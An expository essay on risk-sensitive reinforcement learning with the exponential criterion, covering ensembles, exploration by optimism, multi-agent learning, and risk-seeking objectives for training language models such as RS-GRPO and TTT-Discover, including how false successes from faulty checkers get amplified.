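An agent should treat randomness in the environment differently from error in the simulator, but it can't distinguish the two with only one model. A common approach is to train an *ensemble*, several networks fitted to the same data. Their predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce, so the size of the difference is a rough measure of model uncertainty.

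Rigter and colleagues analyse a case in which each network predicts a normally distributed next state with standard deviation σ_A, and the networks' average predictions differ with standard deviation σ_E. If the value of the next state changes by K per unit, the variance of that value is K²(σ_A² + σ_E²). Their algorithm doesn't use the exponential criterion, but for a normal distribution the criterion just adds half of β times the variance. The value of an action therefore changes by

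(β/2)K²(σ_A² + σ_E²).

A negative β penalises both noise and disagreement, and a positive β rewards both. Since disagreement is greatest where data are scarce, a positive β draws the agent to where its simulator is least reliable. Suppose K is 1, a familiar action has an average predicted value of 1, and an unfamiliar one has 0.5. Both have noise of 0.5, but the networks' predictions agree for the familiar action and disagree with a standard deviation of 2 for the unfamiliar one. This disagreement alone makes the agent switch to the unfamiliar action once β exceeds 0.25.

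Since the two variances enter separately, a designer can give each its own risk parameter. With a zero or negative parameter on disagreement, an agent can seek risk in the environment without favoring regions where it has little data. A positive parameter on disagreement makes more sense for an agent that can still collect data and must choose where to explore.

When there are few networks, a single inaccurate one can dominate the exponential tilt. If one of five networks predicts a payoff of 10 and the others predict 0, the average is 2, but a risk-seeking agent with β = 1 values the action at 8.4 and a risk-averse agent with β = −1 values it at 0.22. With 100 networks, one predicting 10 and the rest 0, the risk-seeking agent still values the action at 5.4.

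Rigter and colleagues sample from the whole ensemble afresh at every simulated step, which treats model error as if it were independent noise. Suppose that noise and disagreement between the networks each have a standard deviation of 1 per step. Over ten steps, the total return then has a variance of 20. If one network's error persisted for all ten steps, the variance would be 10 + 100 = 110. At β = 0.1, the bonus for variance would be 1 with fresh sampling and 5.5 with the persistent error. Fresh sampling therefore restrains a risk-seeking agent, but it also makes a risk-averse agent less cautious about its model than it should be.

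Their algorithm trains a policy in the ensemble while making bad outcomes more likely than the networks predict. One version concentrates on the worst outcomes, and another reweights the whole distribution. To find out where the benefit came from, they removed the risk aversion in one comparison and used only one network in another.

In a currency-trading task with a random exchange rate, the full algorithm averaged 64.0 on its worst 10% of runs, compared with 31.4 without risk aversion and 61.3 with a single network. Risk aversion there mostly guarded against noise, and it lowered the average over all runs from 99.7 to 78.8. The robot-walking benchmarks are deterministic, so risk aversion can help there only by guarding against errors in the simulator. Without it, training diverged for two of the three robots when the data came from random actions. On another type of dataset, removing it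 lowered one robot's score from about 93 to 55, while the other two did as well or slightly better. The results somewhat overstate the method's offline performance, because Rigter and colleagues tuned its settings by testing in the real environment, which an offline agent can't do.

In tests where random forces pushed the robots, the version that reweights the whole distribution of outcomes did worse than the version that uses only the bad outcomes. Rigter and colleagues suggest that this was because the first version trained the policy on some over-optimistic predictions. They didn't test a risk-seeking agent, which would train on many more such predictions.

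Avoiding actions whose outcomes the models disagree about can also keep an agent from finding better behaviour than it already knows. Radic Webster and Flach (2021), in *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, penalised action sequences whose predicted states varied widely across an ensemble. The agent stayed in familiar regions as intended but earned less reward.

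### One exponential per step or one for the whole return

The step-by-step criterion, which keeps β fixed, differs from the whole-return criterion because it takes certainty equivalents before discounting rather than after. Let γ be the discount factor, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Discounting a gamble and then taking its certainty equivalent at β gives the same result as taking the certainty equivalent at γβ and then discounting. For an event t steps away, the whole-return criterion therefore uses γ^t β, while the step-by-step criterion uses the full β.

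The gap can be large for distant payoffs. Suppose γ is 0.9, β is 1, and the simulator predicts a 5% chance of winning 10 in 20 steps. A risk-neutral agent values this at 0.06, an agent with the whole-return criterion at 0.11, and one with the step-by-step criterion at 0.85. Distant predictions are often the least reliable because errors accumulate along a simulated trajectory, so the step-by-step criterion can make a risk-seeking agent much more exposed to these errors.

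For the risk-averse case, Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* that the step-by-step value of a policy that doesn't change with time never exceeds its whole-return value. They also show that the two criteria can rank such policies differently. If rewards are nonnegative and every policy eventually ends the episode, the gap between the best values of the two criteria's exponential objectives shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ as γ approaches 1.

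In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 0 and leaves the state unchanged. A risky action gives a reward of 1 but has a 1% chance of leading to a state that gives −10 at every step forever. With γ = 0.9, a risk-neutral agent prefers the risky action, but its value under the step-by-step criterion with β = −0.1 is −47.6. Under the whole-return criterion, taking the risk once and then staying safe is worth −43.1. The values differ because the step-by-step criterion applies the exponential to the bad state's full value of −100, while the whole-return criterion first discounts that value to −90.

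Thoppe and colleagues also gave learning algorithms for the step-by-step criterion. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Naskar, Vivek and colleagues, 2026) tested them on a walk along a cliff, where the chance of slipping was 2% in the row beside the cliff, 80% in the next row and zero in the top row. One of the algorithms took much the same short route as a risk-neutral agent at β = −0.0001, and both algorithms moved to safer routes at β = −10. Neither paper covers positive β.

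### Experiments with a changed environment

Noorani and colleagues directly tested positive β under simulator error in a pole-balancing study. They trained agents for 2,000 episodes at one pole length and then tested them at shorter and longer ones, averaging over ten training runs with different random seeds. With a basic policy-gradient method, agents with β = −0.1, 0 and 0.1 performed similarly at the training length. At other lengths, the risk-neutral agent's worst 10% of results deteriorated quickly, while both risk-sensitive agents stayed stable over a wider range, the risk-averse one most of all. With a second algorithm, which also learns a value function, positive β was slightly more robust than zero, and negative β was much more robust.

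Pole-balancing gives a risk-seeking agent little to be wrong about, so positive β need not do worse than zero here, even though the example of the robot on the ice suggests it should. The physics is deterministic apart from the starting position, so the tilt from β falls almost entirely on the agent's own random actions. The agent earns one unit of reward for each step that the pole stays up, and the limit on the number of steps rules out spuriously large returns. Part of the advantage may come from faster learning, since the risk-neutral version of the second algorithm needed 5,000 episodes to reach a similar level. On a harder double-pendulum task, the second algorithm benefited only from negative β, and only for small changes in length.

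Enders and colleagues applied the criterion to soft actor-critic, a more modern algorithm, on a task with real noise. An agent on a five-by-five grid collects items that appear at random and delivers them to a fixed cell. It gains 15 points per delivery and loses 1 per move. They trained the agent with one spatial pattern of items and tested it on eleven others. They scored each agent by its improvement over a simple greedy rule, as a percentage of the improvement achieved by an agent trained on the test pattern. The risk-neutral agent scored 20%, and the best risk-averse agent, with β = −2, scored 53%. More extreme values made training unstable. They expected only risk aversion to help and didn't test positive β.

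Simpler remedies did better than the risk-averse agent on the changed patterns. Rewarding randomness in the policy raised the score to 60%, and replacing at least 40% of the training items with items in random places raised it to between 60% and 80%. The risk-averse agent did better than both remedies on the original pattern, where it also beat the risk-neutral agent.

This gain probably doesn't come from caution about where items will appear. The exact formula takes the logarithm of an average over next states, which a single recorded transition can't estimate without bias. Enders and colleagues use the one recorded next state anyway. Training then averages over next states in the ordinary way, so the exponential applies only to the randomness in the policy's choice of next action. The algorithm in effect holds the dynamics fixed, and the remaining effect fades as the policy becomes less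 random. The gain more likely comes from how β changes the course of training.

In the latest of these experiments, Jonnalagadda and colleagues trained a portfolio agent on real US share prices from 2013 to 2019, used 2020 to choose settings, and tested it on 2021 to 2023. The agent could sell shares short and borrow without limit. Its reward was the logarithm of each day's growth in wealth, so β = 0 corresponds to the Kelly investor.

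| β | Return, 2021–2023 | Total positions, long and short, as a multiple of wealth |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | +46% | 1.1 |
| −0.05 | +24% | 1.9 |
| −0.01 | +22% | 1.4 |
| 0 | −90% | 8.8 |
| 0.01 | −85% | 2.4 |
| 0.05 | −75% | 16 |
| 0.10 | −50% | 17 |

Every risk-averse agent made money. The other four agents all lost heavily, the risk-neutral one the most and the most risk-seeking one the least. Maximum drawdowns, however, were deeper for positive β than for β = 0. Some of the other figures don't fit the returns. For instance, the agent that gained 46% has a reported Sharpe ratio of −0.86 for the same three years, but an agent that made money with so little borrowing should have a positive ratio.

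The role of β in this algorithm is also a problem. The learning target includes the logarithm of the probability that a learned model assigns to the next state. According to the paper's own analysis, once this model is accurate, the algorithm does ordinary value learning on the reward βr − γH, where H is the entropy (unpredictability) of the next state. In units of reward, this is r − γH/β. A positive β therefore penalises unpredictable transitions and a negative β rewards them, the opposite of what the criterion intends. If the agent's trades don't affect the market's next state, H is the same for every portfolio and β shouldn't change their ranking. In that case, the differences in the table may reflect how each agent trained more than its attitude to risk.

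In the same paper's simulated movement tasks, risk-seeking agents did worse when their value function had more features. With 128 features, the policy followed rare lucky trajectories and collapsed, but it stayed stable with 32. Risk-averse agents did better with more features. A more flexible value function can fit a few lucky outcomes more closely, and a risk-seeking agent is most likely to act on them.

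## Exploring an unknown environment

A learned simulator repeats its errors every time the agent plans in it. If the agent instead carries out each plan in the real environment and refits its model to the results, it gets new evidence, mostly about the places its plans lead to. When a model error makes a plan look good, the agent tries the plan and discovers the error. This is the best argument for risk-seeking, and it is also the reasoning behind *optimism under uncertainty*, a standard approach to exploration in which the agent acts as if the most favourable model that fits its data were true.

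### Why an optimist's loss shows up in its data

Let V(π, m) be the expected return of policy π if model m is true. Before each episode, an optimistic agent looks through all the models that fit its data and picks the policy π and the model m that together give the highest value. Let m\* be the true model and π\* the best policy for it. If m\* is among the models that fit, then V(π, m) ≥ V(π\*, m\*), because the agent could have picked π\* and m\*. Subtracting V(π, m\*) from both sides gives

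V(π\*, m\*) − V(π, m\*) ≤ V(π, m) − V(π, m\*).

The left side is the loss from error and the right side is the overstatement, both measured by expected return. An optimist's loss therefore never exceeds its overstatement, which the agent can estimate by comparing the return it expected with the returns it gets. If the returns match the expectation on average, the policy is the best one. A pessimist's loss can exceed its overstatement. The agent that avoided a good option because it wrongly expected a disaster had an overstatement of zero and still lost 1.

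*Tractable Optimism* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the resulting guarantee. The loss in each episode is limited by the model's prediction error, which shrinks as data accumulate. The total loss over N episodes, called the *regret*, then grows only in proportion to √N, so the average loss per episode tends to zero.

### Risk-seeking over models

Searching over policies and models together is usually intractable. Bhole and colleagues replace the strict limit on which models the agent may consider with a penalty for moving away from its current estimate. Suppose the agent's beliefs are a probability distribution q over models. It may plan with a more favourable distribution q′, at a cost of KL(q′‖q)/β. By the duality with relative entropy, the best it can do with policy π is

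(1/β) log E_q[exp(βV(π, m))].

This is the exponential criterion with a positive β, applied to uncertainty about the model. For small β, the mean–variance approximation turns it into

E_q[V] + (β/2) Var_q[V].

The variance here is across models, because V is already an expectation over environment noise. The agent therefore gets a bonus only for uncertainty that data can reduce. If the agent's beliefs are concentrated around one estimate, the bonus is largest for policies whose value depends most on the parameters the agent knows least about.

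For the two ticket machines from the start, an agent with β = 0.14 valued a single play on either at 1.015 when the exponential covered all the uncertainty. When the exponential covers only uncertainty about the model, the agent values a play on the machine known to pay on 5% of plays at 0.5, but still values a play on the one with a 5% chance of always paying at 1.015. It therefore prefers a sure payoff of 1 to the first machine but tries the second, and a single play reveals whether that machine always pays.

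That play lowers the agent's expected payoff in the current round by 0.5. But it has a 5% chance of revealing a machine worth 9 more than the sure payoff in every later round, which adds 0.45 in expectation per later round. The play is therefore worthwhile on average if at least two rounds remain after it. A risk-neutral agent that planned for its own learning would also make it, but one that judged each round separately never would. A positive β is thus a simple but imperfect substitute for calculating the value of the information, because the agent with β = 0.14 would also try the machine in the last round, when the information is useless.

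The general method of Bhole and colleagues also penalises departures from the previous episode's policy. If both penalties have the same weight, the equations become linear, and the agent can compute values by averaging over trajectories simulated with its old policy and current model. In this version, however, the agent tilts the model's transition probabilities directly, so it also counts on favourable noise if the model includes any. If the model is a single deterministic estimate, tilting changes nothing, so the agent has no optimism about the dynamics.

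The paper outlines the approach but does not test it. The main guarantee, that regret still grows only as √N when the penalties rule out some policies and models, remains unproven. Other open questions are how β should change over time, how the method compares with existing ones, whether other distance measures would work better, and how to keep the agent from exploring dangerous regions.

Keeping β fixed over time can stop exploration too soon. Suppose the variance of an option's estimated value is 16/n after n tries. At β = 1 the bonus is 8/n. After 100 tries, the bonus is 0.08 while the standard error of the estimate is 0.4, so the bonus would do little to offset slightly unlucky early results from a good option.

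### The cost of learning under each sign

If the exponential covers environment noise as well, learning becomes much more expensive. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, study episodes of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, where the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities. They measure regret by the agent's own criterion. Over T steps in total, when the run and the episodes are long enough, the worst-case regret of any algorithm is at least of order

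((exp(|β|H/2) − 1)/|β|) √(T log T).

Only the size of β appears in this bound, so the cost grows exponentially for risk-seeking and risk-averse agents alike.

The proof uses a choice between two options. For a positive β, each option pays H with a probability of about exp(−βH) and otherwise pays nothing, and one is slightly more likely to pay. With βH = 10, an option pays about once in 22,000 plays. This rare payout still has about half the weight in the tilted distribution, because its probability multiplied by exp(βH) is about 1, which matches the contribution of all the plays that pay nothing. The agent's ranking of the options therefore depends on an event that it almost never sees. For a negative β, each option nearly always pays H but pays nothing with a probability of about exp(−|β|H), and this rare failure has about half the weight.

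Replacing each payoff R with H − R and reversing the sign of β turns one case into the other, with the better and worse options swapped, so telling the options apart takes the same number of plays in both cases.

The options in these cases differ very little in expected return. If β = 1, H = 10, and the two options' jackpots have probabilities of 1 and 2 in 22,000, choosing the worse option lowers the risk-seeking agent's own objective by 0.41 per play but its expected return by only about 0.0005. The figures are the same for a risk-averse agent facing the mirror-image disasters. The bound therefore shows that both agents need a great deal of data to satisfy their own preferences, but not that their average returns while learning are equal.

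The original algorithms' upper bounds contained exp(3|β|H²), which is far larger than this lower bound, but later work has narrowed the gap. Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, bound the number of episodes needed to find a nearly optimal policy. Their upper and lower bounds both grow as exp(|β|G), where G is the largest total reward possible in one episode, and they match up to logarithmic factors when the required accuracy is high. If an episode has 100 steps but at most one reward of 1, G is 1 rather than 100, so exp(|β|G) can be much smaller than exp(|β|H). For discounted problems with the step-by-step criterion, Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the number of samples needed grows as exp(|β|/(1 − γ)), again for both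 signs of β. The remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds is polynomial in 1/(1 − γ).

The algorithms of Fei and colleagues explore optimistically whatever the sign of β, so an agent can be averse to noise but optimistic about its model. For a positive β, they add a bonus to the estimated average of exp(βR). For a negative β, they subtract it, which also raises the estimated value, because a smaller exponential average then means a better policy. The algorithms also cap every estimate at the largest reward still obtainable, which limits how large a mistakenly predicted reward can be.

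### Exploration methods and their results

*Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (O'Donoghue, 2023) applies the exponential only to epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the model, and adjusts β automatically. The agent's objective adds two bonuses to the expected reward: (β/2)σ² for an action whose value has uncertainty σ, and H/β for randomness in the policy, where H is now the policy's entropy. Under the method's assumptions, the maximum of this objective is at least the expected value of the true optimum for every β. The lowest of these upper bounds is the tightest, so the method chooses the policy to maximise the objective and β to minimise it.

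For a single decision with a given entropy H, minimising βσ²/2 + H/β gives β = √(2H)/σ and an uncertainty bonus of σ√(H/2). If σ falls as 1/√n, the bonus does too, whereas with a fixed β it would fall as 1/n. β rises as the agent learns, but the agent still explores less because σ² falls faster than β rises.

The resulting regret is at most of order σ√(SAT), up to logarithmic factors, for S states, A actions and T steps, where σ now stands for the initial uncertainty. The bound has no term exponential in the horizon. Regret is measured in ordinary expected return, averaged over the agent's prior beliefs, so risk-seeking serves here as a means of earning a high average return. The guarantee requires an exact solution and a prior that treats different steps of the episode as independent. The practical algorithm, which trains a neural network by gradient steps, has no known guarantee.

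O'Donoghue tested that algorithm on DeepSea, a grid in which the agent moves down one row per step and must go right every time to reach a reward in the far corner. An agent that moves at random succeeds about once in 16,000 episodes at a depth of 14 rows, and practically never at 50. Within 100,000 episodes, an ordinary learning algorithm solved grids up to a depth of about 14. Two other exploration methods, one of which simply added an uncertainty bonus to the reward, reached about 50. The risk-seeking algorithm reached 100 with no clear decline. At a depth of 250, it found the goal in 99 of 100 runs of a million episodes each.

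DeepSea is designed to reward persistent exploration, so we should expect smaller gaps elsewhere. On 57 Atari video games, a version that also reused old data matched the ordinary algorithm's best median score with about 1.8 times fewer frames. On DeepSea at a depth of 100, reusing data sped up learning, but the agent found the goal in 93 of 100 runs instead of 99.

*Curious iLQR* (Bechtle, Lin and colleagues, 2019) tried the idea earlier on a physical robot. Its controller repeatedly approximates the robot's motion as linear and solves a Riccati equation with a positive β, using the variance of the learned model's predictions in place of the noise variance. The controller then plans as if outcomes will be good where the model is uncertain, so the arm moves into those regions and the new data reduce the variance.

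A seven-jointed arm learned to reach for four targets, with three runs per target and no prior data. A run succeeded if the hand came within 10 cm of the target, and otherwise ended after eight rounds of learning. On average, the curious controller took 3.5 rounds and ended 7 cm from the target, while the ordinary controller took 5.9 rounds and ended 14 cm away. The ordinary controller failed in six of its twelve runs. When the learned models were then used to guide the arm to new targets, it missed by 26 cm on average with the curious controller's models and by 70 cm with the ordinary controller's.

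In a simulation with a two-jointed arm, exploration made the controller reach its first target one round later than the ordinary controller did, but it then reached a second target immediately. The method also doesn't fully separate uncertainty that more data can reduce from uncertainty that it can't, since the model's predictive variance includes measurement noise.

### Optimism about partners

An agent can also be optimistic about its own choices, as when a language model explores possible answers in training, or about the choices of partners who are also learning. Suppose two agents each get a reward of 10 if both attempt a joint task, an agent that attempts it alone gets −10, and staying out always gives 1. If each attempts it half the time at first, the average reward for an attempt is 0, so risk-neutral agents learn to stay out. Agents with β above about 0.02 value an attempt at more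 than 1 and start attempting it more often. Once each does so more than 55% of the time, even a risk-neutral agent would attempt it. The agents' optimism was wrong at first, but acting on it raised the average reward for an attempt above 1. If a coin had decided the outcome instead of a partner, that average would have stayed at 0.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, build a learning method on this effect. They apply the exponential to the agents' joint policy but not to the environment's transition probabilities. Once the agents stop choosing at random, there are no favourable deviations left to consider, so the optimistic value equals the ordinary one.

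In a small grid with two agents, the best position gave a penalty of 10 if either agent strayed by one step. Risk-neutral learning settled on a worse but more forgiving position, while optimistic learning found the best one. In a second task, two agents tilted a table to keep a ball centred, with ten runs per method:

| Method | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, β = 0.04 | 169.2 | 1.6 |
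| Optimistic, β = 0.01 | 168.6 | 2.0 |
| Optimistic, β = 0.003 | 168.1 | 2.5 |
| Hysteretic learning, which reacts less to bad results | 167.9 | 2.0 |
| Ordinary independent learning | 167.1 | 4.1 |

The evidence from the second task is weak, because the best setting leads each of the last two methods by only about one and a half standard errors. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, among deterministic policies, learning can stop at exactly those where no agent gains by changing its policy alone. These include the forgiving position in the grid, so the theory doesn't guarantee the best outcome. Their learning rule also assumes deterministic transitions. In a noisy environment, it would average exponentials over the next state and again rely on lucky noise.

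### When correction fails

Favourable errors correct themselves only if the agent observes the true outcome, survives its mistakes, gets enough further trials, and considers the true model possible. The false jackpot shows what happens when the agent does not observe the outcome. With β = 0.2 and an initial 5% estimate for a false prize of 10, the agent stopped playing after 9 blanks, having lost 9 compared with the safe option. Suppose instead that it sees its payoff only if it pays 0.5 to check. Checking makes the current play worth less, so an agent that judges one play at a time never checks. Its estimate stays at 5%, which makes the false jackpot as permanent as a false disaster, and it loses 1,000 over 1,000 rounds. If it had checked every play, it would have lost only 13.5 in total, from nine losses of 1 and nine fees of 0.5.

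Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, describe the same failure in a corridor with a small coin at the near end and a large one at the far end. The agent sees what a coin is worth only after pressing a button that carries a penalty. An optimistic agent overrates both coins equally, so it takes the nearer one and never presses the button. Their alternative separates exploration from valuation. At intervals, the agent heads for the combination of situation and action it has tried least, even if it estimates that going there is a waste.

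That works only if some action reveals each reward. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* that an optimistic agent will forever seek a reward it can never observe. Their algorithm assumes the worst about any reward it has never seen, while a second exploration process makes sure it tries to observe every reward it can. It learned faster than the earlier method in more than 48 benchmarks. However, the agent passes up a good option if it can never see the reward. Both methods also assume that a reward is either hidden or shown correctly, so neither protects against incorrectly reported rewards.

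The risk of destruction matters more at higher β, because the agent takes longer to give up. If each play for the false jackpot also has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has a 9% chance of being destroyed before it stops at β = 0.2 and an 88% chance at β = 0.5. Other ways of exploring carry this danger too. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) considers agents guaranteed to end up acting optimally in any environment. Unless the environment offers near-maximal rewards forever, such an agent has to keep trying everything, so it eventually either destroys itself or becomes unable to do so.

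Trials can also run out. An agent with β = 1 would still be playing for the false jackpot after 1,000 blanks.

An agent can't learn the truth if its set of models excludes it, even with unlimited, harmless and fully observed trials. Suppose every model it considers gives the jackpot a probability of at least 5%, but the true probability is zero. Blanks then lower its estimate to 5% but no further. A risk-neutral agent stops playing once the estimate falls below 10%, but an agent with β = 0.2 stops only below 3.5%, so it plays forever. Its returns are lower than it predicts in every round, but none of its models can explain the shortfall.

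## Training a language model to find one best solution

A language model can explore by writing many answers to the same problem. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training usually aims for a high average score, but someone who wants faster code or a better mathematical construction needs only one excellent answer, so a positive β is a natural choice. As with the agent that never saw its true payoff, the danger is that more attempts don't correct a wrong score.

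The same answer normally gets the same score each time, so nearly all the randomness comes from the model's choices, which training can change. On a single problem, the best policy for every β is therefore to always give the highest-scoring answer, even if that score is wrong. The value of β still affects how the policy changes during training and, when one model trains on many problems, how much each problem counts.

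### Escaping a good answer to find a better one

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, samples a group of N answers to each problem and gives each answer an *advantage*, which sets how strongly training raises or lowers its probability. In the simplest version, the advantage is the answer's score minus the group's average. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, replace it with

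A_i = (1/β)(exp(βr_i)/m − 1), where m is the group's average of exp(βr).

Here r_i is the score of answer i, and the fraction is the answer's tilted probability divided by its original share of 1/N. As β goes to zero, the formula approaches the score minus the average score. The rest of the algorithm stays the same, and the result is called RS-GRPO.

The first test of the method was a choice among 100 options with fixed rewards. The best option had a reward of 1.0, but the policy started out concentrated around another with a reward of 0.6. Policies with β below 4 settled at 0.6, while those with β of 4 or more found the best option.

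A smaller example shows how risk-neutral training gets stuck. Suppose three answers score 1, 0.6 and 0, and the model gives them with probabilities of 1%, 59% and 40%. The average score is 0.364, so training pushes up the first two answers. But it pushes each answer in proportion to how often the model gives it, and the probabilities must add up to one, so a small risk-neutral step raises the common answer's probability and lowers the best one's. A small step at β = 4 raises the best answer's probability. Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough β always does this, but that increasing β further eventually slows learning, because the best answer's weight has an upper limit while the factor 1/β keeps shrinking.

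They then trained five language models on mathematics problems. In the table, *pass@1* is the percentage of problems that a single attempt solves, and *pass@32* is the percentage that at least one of 32 attempts solves, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Model | Before training, pass@1 / pass@32 | GRPO | RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
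| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

Most of the benefit is in pass@32, as expected from an objective that emphasizes the best attempt. For the second model, 8% of the problems that GRPO never solved became occasionally solvable, and 3% moved the other way. RS-GRPO also made a few more mistakes on problems that GRPO always solved. Jiang and colleagues tested β values of 0, 2, 4 and 8. With higher values, the model solved more of the training problems at least once, but its average training score rose more slowly. They recommend a value of 2.

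For some models, RS-GRPO still lowered pass@32, but by less than GRPO did. On a benchmark of 500 problems, Llama-3.1-8B had a pass@32 of 89.6% before training, 78.4% after GRPO and 83.8% after RS-GRPO. A positive β may not be the only way to widen the range of problems a model can solve. *RiskPO* (2025) reports that a risk-averse objective has a similar benefit and prevents premature overconfidence.

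### Training for the best of k attempts

If answers score either 1 or 0, β has no effect on how training treats one answer relative to another on the same problem. It only multiplies the whole update for that problem. With a share p of correct answers, the multiplier is

(exp(β) − 1)/(β(1 + p(exp(β) − 1))).

At β = 4, the derivative of the risk-seeking objective with respect to the model's success probability is 13.4 for a problem that the model almost never solves, 0.48 for one it solves half the time, and 0.25 for one it nearly always solves. A risk-neutral learner makes its largest updates on problems it solves 50% of the time. A risk-seeking learner makes its largest updates on problems it solves 27% of the time at β = 2 and 12% of the time at β = 4.

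Training directly for pass@k has a similar effect. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so the multiplier is k(1 − p)^(k−1). With k = 13, the multiplier is close to the one for β = 4 on the hardest problems, but it is only 0.003 on a problem the model solves half the time. Jiang and colleagues argue that RS-GRPO does better on single attempts because it keeps learning from problems the model already solves fairly often. A pass@k method they tested on Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a pass@32 of 51.0%, higher than RS-GRPO's, but a lower pass@1 of 26.2%.

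As β grows, the multiplier becomes proportional to 1/p, and training then maximises the logarithm of the success probability. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, study this limit, using the expansion

log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

Each power (1 − p)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail, so maximising log p means training for every pass@k at once, with weight 1/k. MaxRL averages the updates from successful attempts only. With N attempts, the expected update matches the first N terms of the series, so additional attempts change the objective as well as reducing noise. In an image-classification test, MaxRL came close to exact maximum-likelihood training when it had enough attempts per image. Risk-neutral training made almost no progress from its low starting success rate, even with 1,024 attempts per image.

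### Training on the problem itself

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, go further and train the model on one problem at a time. Their system, TTT-Discover, aims only to find an answer better than the best known. For attempts that start from an earlier solution s, the objective is

log E[exp(β(s)R)],

averaged over the starting solutions. Each attempt gets the weight w = exp(βR)/E[exp(βR)]. Its advantage is w − 1, minus a small penalty for departing from the reference policy, which here is the model before this training.

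Choosing one β for every problem proved difficult. A large β made early training unstable, while a small one produced almost no learning signal later, when improvements became tiny. TTT-Discover therefore chooses β separately for each group of attempts, raising it until the relative entropy between the tilted weights and equal weights reaches log 2, or about 0.69. Spreading all the weight evenly over half of the attempts would give the same relative entropy. Because β adjusts, multiplying all the scores by a positive constant no longer changes how risk-seeking the agent is.

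Each run has 50 training steps of 512 attempts, in eight groups of 64, and costs about $500 with the open model gpt-oss-120b. Each group starts from one solution in an archive. The system favours solutions that rank highly, have led to high scores or have had few attempts, and it judges a solution by the best attempt that started from it, not the average. The highest scores affect the training weights, the archive and the final choice of answer, but β affects only the training weights.

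TTT-Discover set several records at the time. It lowered the upper bound in Erdős' minimum overlap problem, a question in combinatorial number theory, from 0.380924 to 0.380876, an improvement 16 times larger than the previous one. It also wrote programs that would have won two past AtCoder programming contests and improved a method for removing noise from single-cell biology data. On a second mathematical inequality, it reached 0.959, short of the best known bound of 0.961.

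One of its tasks was to speed up TriMul, an operation in protein-structure prediction, by writing a *kernel*, a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU). Yuksekgonul and colleagues repeated this task with parts of the system removed. The best kernel written by a human took 1,371 microseconds (μs).

| Training objective | Starting point of attempts | Best runtime (μs) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, adaptive β | Archive | 1,203 |
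| Exponential, β = 2 | Archive | 1,484 |
| Expected score (β = 0) | Archive | 1,986 |
| No training | Archive | 2,061 |
| Exponential, adaptive β | From scratch | 5,274 |
| Expected score (β = 0) | From scratch | 5,329 |
| No training | From scratch | 5,352 |

Reusing earlier solutions made the largest difference. Risk-seeking helped a great deal when the archive was used, but hardly at all without it. These results come from a single task, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the alternatives. The score also measured what they wanted, so the comparison doesn't show how β affects training on a faulty score.

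### The effect of one false success

Suppose 64 attempts at a problem are all wrong, but the checker scores one of them 1 and the rest 0. A risk-neutral learner gives this false success a weight of 1/64, or 1.6%, and an advantage of 0.98. Exponential tilting with β = 4 raises the weight to 54.6/(54.6 + 63), or 46%, and the advantage to (64 × 0.464 − 1)/4, or about 7.2.

The original GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of scoring errors. The standard deviation here is only 0.124, so the false success gets an advantage of 7.9 even without the exponential. RS-GRPO is therefore not seven times as vulnerable as the original GRPO. Jiang and colleagues omit the division from both RS-GRPO and their baseline.

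A multiplier common to all problems acts like a higher learning rate, so it is fairer to compare the problem with the false success to other problems. The last column below shows how much more each method favours that problem over a half-solved one, relative to risk-neutral training without the division.

| Method | Advantage of the false success | Extra weight relative to a half-solved problem |
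|---|---|---|
| β = 0, no division | 0.98 | 1 |
| β = 2 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Original GRPO | 7.9 | 4.0 |
| β = 4 | 7.2 | 15 |
| β = 8 | 7.7 | 31 |
| MaxRL | 63 | 32 |

By this measure, the original GRPO is about as exposed as RS-GRPO at the recommended β = 2. The extra weight on hard problems matters because accepted answers to those problems are the most likely to be wrong. If a checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, about 1% of accepted answers are wrong on a problem the model solves half the time, and 91% are wrong on a problem it solves once in a thousand attempts.

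TTT-Discover's limit on relative entropy caps the influence of a single attempt. If the other 63 scores are equal, one false success gets 31% of the weight, however high its score. If the false success scores 1 and the others score 0, this weight corresponds to β = 3.4. At a fixed β of 4, raising the false score from 1 to 2 would increase its weight from 46% to 98%. But the limit also increases the influence of small errors. A false score only 0.01 above the others also gets 31% of the weight, but would get only 1.6% at a fixed β of 4.

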